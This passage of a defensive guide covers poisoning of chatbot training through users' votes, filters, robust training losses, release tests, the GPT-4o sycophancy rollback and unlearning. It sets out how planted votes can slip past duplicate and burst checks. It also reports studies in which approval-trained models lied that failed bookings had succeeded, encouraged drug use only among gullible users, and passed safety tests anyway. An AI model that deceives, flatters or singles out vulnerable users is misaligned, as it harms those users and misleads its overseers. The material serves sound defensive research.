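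Against gaslight trolls, even the best method, at 21%, did no better than leaving the data alone. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the messages these trolls wrote, so the checking model learned the trolls' labels and treated honest labels as suspicious. An attacker who supplies nearly all the votes on an obscure subject would have the same advantage.

The researchers also tested a softer method on BlenderBot 3's real users. It scores each message by combining that message's trustworthiness with the average for the same user's other messages. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, it identified poor-quality messages better than scoring each message alone. The test covered only poor-quality messages, however, which are easier to spot than dishonest votes.

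### What Meta did with BlenderBot's conversations

Meta then trained a new model, BlenderBot 3x, on its users' conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) describes the model and the data. Meta released the data, which contains over 353,000 conversations, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. They put the adversarial share at around 30%, although their counts for the part they analysed give 26% (60,128 of 227,637 conversations). A small trial before the launch and before any press coverage drew far less hostility, so operators can't rely on a small, unpublicised test to predict the proportion of hostile users after a public release.

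Many hostile users still gave sincere feedback. In adversarial conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, but only 36% of those that users had marked as off-topic. Even friendly users' dislikes were often unreliable. Overall, the workers approved of 53% of the messages that users had called nonsensical.

The researchers cleaned the feedback by dropping users who disagreed too often with a model trained on everyone else's votes. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid workers alone gave 88.8%, and combining those with the cleaned votes gave 89.2%. Paid workers also supplied the test answers, which somewhat favours their labels, but buying trusted labels clearly helped more than cleaning 94,428 free ones.

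For the final model, Xu and colleagues used the reward model and a safety classifier to sort the chatbot's messages into good and bad. They discarded thumbs-up examples from anyone who had written unsafe messages, then trained the model to write more like the good messages and less like the bad ones. After three iterations, workers judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%, and the share of inappropriate responses fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The workers judged only responses in safe conversations. Comparing the old model with the new one also doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

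Training the model on good and bad labels did not make it safer under attack. In a smaller, 3-billion-weight version, the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. It rose above 99% only after the researchers added examples of safe replies to unsafe messages.

The release by Xu and colleagues includes a ready-made filter that keeps only conversations in which the user never triggered the safety classifier. This helps against abuse, but it would keep a conversation in which someone politely planted a false claim. It would also drop an honest user's conversation if they swore once.

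### How newer projects clean chat logs

Commercial developers publish little about this step, so research projects are a better guide to current methods. Many use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates from it, which cut it by only 1.4%, from 837,989 to 826,319 conversations. Near-duplicates are a much bigger problem. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template, with small variations, in 81,196 conversations.

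*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also filters by user. It drops users with fewer than three conversations, because they reveal too little about themselves, and users with more than 100, because many of those accounts send automated prompts. A language model then selects users who give meaningful feedback.

Other projects use language models to interpret the feedback. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a model discard empty comments and turn the rest into rules such as "use a non-technical style". The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and training favours the rewrite over the original. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark built from 71,221 sessions with negative feedback, has several models debate whether the chatbot was at fault or the question was unclear.

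These filtering steps mainly remove junk. They may also stop a careless attacker, but a false complaint that is clear and specific could pass as excellent feedback.

### Checking a batch for planted votes

The vote attack that Hillel and colleagues studied is hard to filter out because it doesn't need to break any rules. The request for a random choice is odd, but the response can be harmless in itself, and users are allowed to upvote any response. The steps below assume an attacker who submits 400 prompts to get 200 upvotes.

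Removing exact duplicates catches an attacker who pastes the same prompt every time, but not one who changes a word. Before deleting copies, the operator should record how many there were and which accounts sent them, because later steps need that evidence.

Grouping near-identical prompts across accounts catches more. The 2026 WildChat clean-up removes a conversation if its opening message contains any run of seven words that occurs over 100 times in the collection. An attacker who sent 400 prompts from one template would exceed that limit, but could stay under it by splitting them evenly among five quite different templates. Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several wordings did not weaken the attack, so it is better to group prompts by what they ask for. The WildChat clean-up also had a language model summarise each user's intent, and an operator could group those summaries. Honest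 users also ask for random choices, such as what to cook, so the operator should look for prompts that supply the exact sentence the user later upvotes. This step would still miss an attacker who elicits the claim through many tasks that look unrelated.

An independent judge, usually another language model, can assess each response without seeing the vote. It should also assess the claim without seeing the prompt, because the user asked for one of two statements and a response that gives either one looks correct. A good judge should doubt a claim about an invented animal when it sees the claim alone, and a code scanner would probably notice a disabled security check. False financial news is harder to catch unless the judge can look up the facts. A reward model trained on users' votes would be a poor judge. Han and colleagues trained one on hearts and found that it was bad at telling factual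 responses from false ones.

Judges can also be wrong when honest users are right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things models don't detect. If the operator deleted every vote the judge disagreed with, the remaining votes would add little information beyond the judge's own ratings, so it is better to review the disputed votes than to delete them.

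Checking for bursts of ratings catches an attacker who casts many votes quickly. If a subject averages ten independent ratings a day, a day with 22 or more would happen by chance about 0.07% of the time, so an operator watching 10,000 such subjects would get about seven false alarms a day. An attacker who cast 200 votes in one day would be obvious, but one who cast two a day for 100 days would probably never trigger the alarm. A monthly count would be better at detecting the slower attack, because 60 extra votes on top of the usual 300 is about 3.5 standard deviations. News events also cause bursts, and real ratings vary more than this model assumes.

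As with abuse reports, people should review more than a random sample, because 500 ratings drawn from 300,000 have only a 28% chance of including any of 200 planted votes. Reviewers should also see examples from every large group of similar prompts, every burst and every cluster of disagreements with the judge. Hiding the vote and the user's details helps them judge the answer itself. Reviewers will still miss a claim that is plausible and hard to check.

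### How many honest ratings a filter removes

Suppose 1% of 10,000 ratings are malicious. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Discarded | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Kept | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The filter works well for cleaning training data because it cuts the poisoned share from 1% to about 0.1%, and a large service can easily spare the 5% of honest ratings that it discards. But a discarded rating is very poor evidence against the person who gave it, since about 85% of discarded ratings are honest. An operator who closed the accounts behind them would mostly punish innocent people.

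The share of discarded ratings that are malicious depends heavily on how common attackers are. If half the ratings were malicious, as with the users in SafetyMix, about 95% of the discarded ratings would be malicious. A filter that looks precise on such a benchmark can therefore discard mostly honest ratings on a real service, where attackers are rarer.

The number of malicious ratings that remain after filtering also matters. In a month with 300,000 ratings, the same filter would leave 300 of the 3,000 malicious ones, more than the 200 poisoned votes in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment. If all 300 supported one claim, the attack might still work.

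Human review reduces the number of honest ratings lost to filtering. At one minute each, checking 585 ratings takes about ten hours. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, they restore about 470 honest ratings and let four or five malicious ones back in. As with contributor weights, operators should also check whether the lost honest ratings come mainly from one language or region.

### Filtering implicit signals

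An operator can read a complaint and judge whether it makes sense, but an accepted code edit looks the same whether the programmer liked it or wanted to mislead the model. The operator has to look at the surrounding behaviour. If an account accepts nearly every suggestion within a fraction of a second and deletes it a minute later, the acceptances are probably worthless. Waiting a day to see whether an edit survives would remove many of these acceptances, but not those for insecure code that an attacker deliberately kept.

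Some honest users also behave in ways that look suspicious. A programmer may accept a rough suggestion because rewriting it is faster than starting from scratch. Operators should therefore compare each account with those of people doing similar work and limit its influence on training, rather than treat unusual behaviour as proof of an attack.

A feedback signal can also mislead when every user is sincere. For example, people sometimes write a long reply because they are angry. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang and colleagues trained models to rank BlenderBot's possible responses by what users did next. The most popular version favoured responses that drew replies of at least 20 words. Human judges preferred its responses to the original's by 12 percentage points, but the share of unfriendly responses rose from 9% to 12.5%.

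Favouring joyful replies of at least five words had a margin of 9.5 points and reduced unfriendly responses to 6%. That makes it a better signal when users are honest, but an attacker could easily fake it by writing a cheerful sentence after every false claim. A filter that checked only the reply would miss this, so an operator has to protect the signal from manipulation as well as choose a good one.

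### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of finding bad labels, a developer can change the training loss so that they do less harm. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two such losses. Both start from the ordinary DPO loss for a pair of responses, here written L(A over B) when the user preferred A. They assume that each recorded preference is reversed with the same probability ε:

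conservative loss = (1 − ε) × L(A over B) + ε × L(B over A)

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss makes training less confident in every label, while the robust loss corrects for label errors on average. If A is really better and ε is 10%, the robust loss multiplies L(A over B) by 1.125 when the label is right and by −0.125 when it is wrong. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The same calculation for L(B over A) gives 0, so on average the model trains as if every label were correct. However, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so when ε is 40% the bound is five times as large as with clean labels.

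The correction fails when an attacker chooses which labels are wrong, because the errors are then spread unevenly and knowing the exact overall error rate doesn't help. The group described earlier supplied 9% of all ratings but 99% of those on one obscure topic. If the ratings are comparisons between pairs and the developer sets ε to 9%, the average multiplier on that topic is (0.99 − 0.09)/0.82 = 1.10 for the false preference and −0.10 for the true one. The robust loss therefore pushes the model towards the false answer slightly harder than ordinary DPO would if every label favoured that answer.

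*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and even against these random errors, both losses did noticeably worse at the higher rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate error probability for each example. Its method ignores an example with a 50% chance of being wrong and can train in the opposite direction if the chance is higher. This could help against a concentrated attack, but only if the developer can estimate those probabilities correctly. If an attacker casts most of the votes on a topic, the honest votes may look like the errors, as they did with the gaslight trolls.

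Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design a defence for chosen errors. They study a simplified model that scores responses by adding up weighted features. If *v* is the difference between two responses' features, reversing the label changes that pair's push on the weights by β*v*, whatever the weights currently are. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each reversal could do. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the *K* pairs with the largest possible effect without trying to work out which labels are false. If the attacker reversed at most *K* of *N* labels, the remaining attack can change the average push by at most:

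*K* × δ / (*N* − *K*)

Here δ is the largest effect that any remaining pair could have. Deleting honest pairs adds a further error.

In the main test, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels. When the attacker chose the pairs with the largest effect, Trim-K reduced the distance between the model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was much smaller against an attacker aiming for a particular result. In that case, the researchers also penalized the model for moving far from its starting weights. The distance was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with Trim-K added.

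The developer also has to guess *K*. Guessing too low invalidates the guarantee, and guessing too high discards more honest data. Against smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack itself. The guarantee covers reversed labels on existing pairs, but chatbot users can also create new pairs. They could create pairs whose two responses differ very little, such as two programs identical except for one insecure setting. Trim-K would probably keep such a pair, because the small difference in features makes it look harmless.

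## Testing an updated model and undoing a bad update

Some poisoned ratings will get past any filter, so an operator also has to test each updated model before releasing it and be able to withdraw it afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a bad update that passed its tests, though as far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

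Besides the reward from users' votes, the update included fresher data and improved how ChatGPT used its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on user approval. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points lower overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

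The automated tests looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model. That approval was weak evidence, because training had just rewarded the model for earning it.

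| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
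| Friday 2 May | It published a detailed account |

The new instructions reduced much of the harm quickly but left the weights unchanged. The rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults in a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly concludes that the system learned to please people immediately instead of helping them.

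OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to block releases over faults in behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned to run an opt-in trial and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. There is some evidence of improvement. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists changes in flattery for a GPT-5 model of −0.69 among free users and −0.75 among paying ones, which presumably mean falls of 69% and 75%. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular update because a few testers had doubts.

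### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

Honest approval from users pushes models towards flattery, even without attackers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It warns that positive feedback can amplify this tendency. Meta's chatbot also learned to say goodbye without an attacker's involvement, as Cursor's learned to avoid edits.

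An operator who finds more unwanted behaviour after an update can't assume that somebody planted it, because it may have come from drift. The two causes need different remedies. Banning accounts does nothing about drift, and giving everyone's votes less weight is a poor response to 200 fake accounts.

Votes may not be the cause of a flattering model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models after each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses, generally added the most social flattery, such as validating whatever the user had done. Results were mixed for another kind of flattery, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Fine-tuning raised it from 24.5% to 53.4% in SmolLM3, but the fine-tuned versions of all three model families still scored below their original base models. An operator should therefore save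 and test a version after every stage to see where a behaviour began.

To check whether suspicious ratings caused the behaviour, the operator can train one version without them and another without an equal number of randomly chosen ratings on the same subjects. If the behaviour disappears only from the first, the suspicious ratings probably caused it. The operator should repeat this a few times because training runs vary. A clear result doesn't prove bad intent, since a group of sincere users could have the same effect. Staff still need evidence about the accounts to judge intent.

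### How approval training can single out a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much harm training on approval can do. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and updated it repeatedly with KTO, the same single-vote method that Hillel and colleagues used. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with users simulated by other language models. The most liked sixteenth of these counted as thumbs-up and the least liked sixteenth as thumbs-down.

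The simulated users wanted therapy, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because these users rewarded it for doing so.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users exploitable, in one case just 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, while giving the rest proper advice.

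It could do this because each conversation included some background about the user. This background made the exploitable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Harmful advice earned approval only when the user seemed exploitable, so the model learned to associate that advice with that kind of background. The exact wording of the background didn't matter.

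Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of advice they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that always gives proper advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, while one that gives each group the advice it likes averages 1. Training favors the second model, but a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the 0.04-point difference.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity missed the problem because their prompts didn't resemble conversations with the exploitable users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The better scores could give a developer false confidence.

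Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though not reliably. In the therapy setting, the model learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, then produced much worse ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

The result resembles a hidden trigger that no attacker planted. Williams and colleagues point out that users could also deliberately train a model to misbehave only towards people with a certain profile. Their study had no real users and used small models, although similar harm appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

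Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2% result. In a related study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, though some of the increases were small. Under one training method, misleading sales pitches from the Llama model rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, while false claims in the Qwen model's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in approval wasn't limited to simulated customers. But the study didn't test whether a model learns to single out a vulnerable minority.

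### The golden set and the side-by-side comparison

An operator should begin with the golden set, because it takes few resources to run and can block a release automatically. Bursztein recommends filling it with known attacks and normal content that represent what the system handles. For a chatbot, this could include factual questions, requests it should refuse, and the same plan described once as the user's own and once as somebody else's, to see whether the chatbot's praise changes. A golden set catches only faults that somebody has thought to test for, so the operator should add new cases after every incident. The operator should also keep the set secret and out of the training data.

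A comparison on real traffic can catch some of the others. The new model processes the same traffic as the old one, but users see only the old model's output. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. The operator of a spam filter can count the emails that the two models classify differently. Two versions of a chatbot phrase almost every answer differently, so a person or another model has to compare the substance of the answers.

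Testing both versions on the same prompts makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that on 10,000 prompts, the new version alone gives a faulty answer to 60 and the old version alone to 30. If the versions were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of √90 ≈ 9.5. The actual difference is 30, or about 3.2 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

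OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method runs a candidate model on recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. It tracks 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and looks for new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time in tests on GPT-5 models.

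*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulating deployment predicted the new rate better than assuming the previous version's rate in 8 of 11 cases. This is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 11% of the time. The method also predicted better than deliberately difficult test prompts in all four cases compared, perhaps partly because models recognise such prompts as tests more often than they do real conversations.

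Outside evaluators rarely have access to private chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public collections of conversations as a substitute. These would help evaluators find common faults, but evaluators would still not know which topics had attracted unusual votes.

### Why a random test misses rare poison

Suppose the poison affects one prompt in 10,000, and the operator tests 5,000 random prompts. The chance of including at least one affected prompt is:

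1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

The operator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting the planted answer at least once. If the model gives that answer to only 16% of the affected prompts, as with the invented facts in the large experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the operator would need about 187,000. The judge also has to recognise the answer as wrong.

A perfect score on 5,000 random prompts shows only that the rate of bad answers is probably below about 6 in 10,000. A service that writes 10 million replies a day could still produce about 6,000 bad ones daily.

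Targeted probes detect poisoning much more reliably than the same number of random prompts. Suppose the operator picks the 200 subjects with the strangest feedback, such as sudden bursts of ratings or many votes from new accounts, and asks 25 ordinary questions about each, for 5,000 in total. If one of those subjects is poisoned and the planted answer appears 16% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.84^25, or about 99%. With 5,000 random prompts, the chance would be about 8%.

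This works only if the poisoned subject is among the 200. The probes should vary in wording. The operator should also replay some of the highest-reward training conversations, and ask the same question on behalf of different kinds of user. These should include vulnerable users, because Williams and colleagues' model would have passed any test that left them out.

### Staged release and stop conditions

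After these tests, the operator can release the new version to 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, then everyone. If the poison affects one reply in 10,000 on the same service, the 1% stage exposes users to about 10 bad replies a day instead of 1,000. But this stage probably won't reveal the problem, because if users rate 0.1% of replies, a bad reply would be rated only about once every 100 days.

Staged release is best at catching common faults that annoy people. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from how users respond to a released model. When users enjoy flattery or believe a false claim, their responses give such a system little evidence of a fault.

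The operator should decide what will stop a release before seeing the results, since it is tempting to explain away a bad result when the new version is popular. Reasonable conditions include:

- a failure on any golden-set case that the operator has marked as essential;
- a rise in faults of more than three standard deviations in the side-by-side comparison;
- a new claim or product recommendation that appears repeatedly on a probed subject;
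- an objection from an experienced tester that nobody has resolved.

Probing 200 subjects will produce false alarms, about two per release if each subject has a 1% chance of one. The operator can check these with fresh questions before blocking anything. An operator who releases a version every five hours has to automate the checks for most of these conditions, and can send unclear cases to staff while the old version keeps running. Bursztein also recommends rehearsing what to do in an emergency, including how to halt the system and whom to call.

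### Recovering from a poisoned update

Restoring the previous version stops the immediate harm if that version is clean. To check, the operator has to keep every version and test the old ones. With 60 saved versions, testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range finds the first bad version in about six tests, as long as the bad behaviour persists once it appears. The attack probably began before the first bad version appeared, so the operator should restart from a version that predates the first suspicious contribution.

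The next step is to remove the suspicious contributions and repeat the training done since that version. This requires a record of where each example came from, when it arrived, which version produced the response, and which models were trained on it. The reward model may need retraining too, since using a poisoned one to train a clean main model would bring the behaviour back. Staff should also review honest users' votes on the poisoned version's answers, because some users will have believed the planted claim and upvoted it. Repeating only these later stages of training takes much less computation than training a language model from scratch.

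Retraining fails if too much of the poison remains. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not eliminate the effect, although the remaining ones made up only about 0.2% of the original data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that unidentified poison can bring a hidden trigger back. When in doubt, a large service should leave out everything from a suspicious cluster of accounts.

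Finally, the operator should repeat the probes on the rebuilt model and on the version from before the attack. If the planted answer never appears in 300 varied attempts, the model probably gives it less than 1% of the time on such questions. The rebuilt model must also pass the ordinary release tests, since removing data may have caused new faults.

### Why further training and unlearning may fail

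Approximate unlearning adjusts a poisoned model, without retraining it from scratch, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods, including further training on clean data. When given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, none of them reliably matched retraining.

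Further training repaired crude damage. In one test, poison had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. But further training typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, which are closer to what someone planting a false claim would want.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simple models. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more training. The other is that clean data may not push the weights in the right direction. If the poison moved the weights along a direction *v*, and *g* is the slope of the loss on clean data, a training step of size η moves them back along *v* by:

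η × (*g* · *v*) / |*v*|

When *g* and *v* are at right angles, *g* · *v* is zero and the step removes none of the poison. For example, more training on maths or cooking might do nothing to correct a false claim about a medicine.

Some unlearning methods work on some attacks. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers removed one kind of hidden trigger by weakening the weights most closely linked to the poisoned examples, even though they had identified only 10% of those examples. Schoepf and Foster improved this method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method did not fully remove a different poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, even when they gave it every poisoned example. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that success varies greatly with the type of attack.

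It can be hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most unlearning methods passed a standard test for traces of particular examples, but a more sensitive test found traces after every method. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) could distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones by slightly altering the inputs, even when no poison was involved. An operator can use unlearning to reduce the harm during retraining, but should still replace the model once the retrained version is ready.
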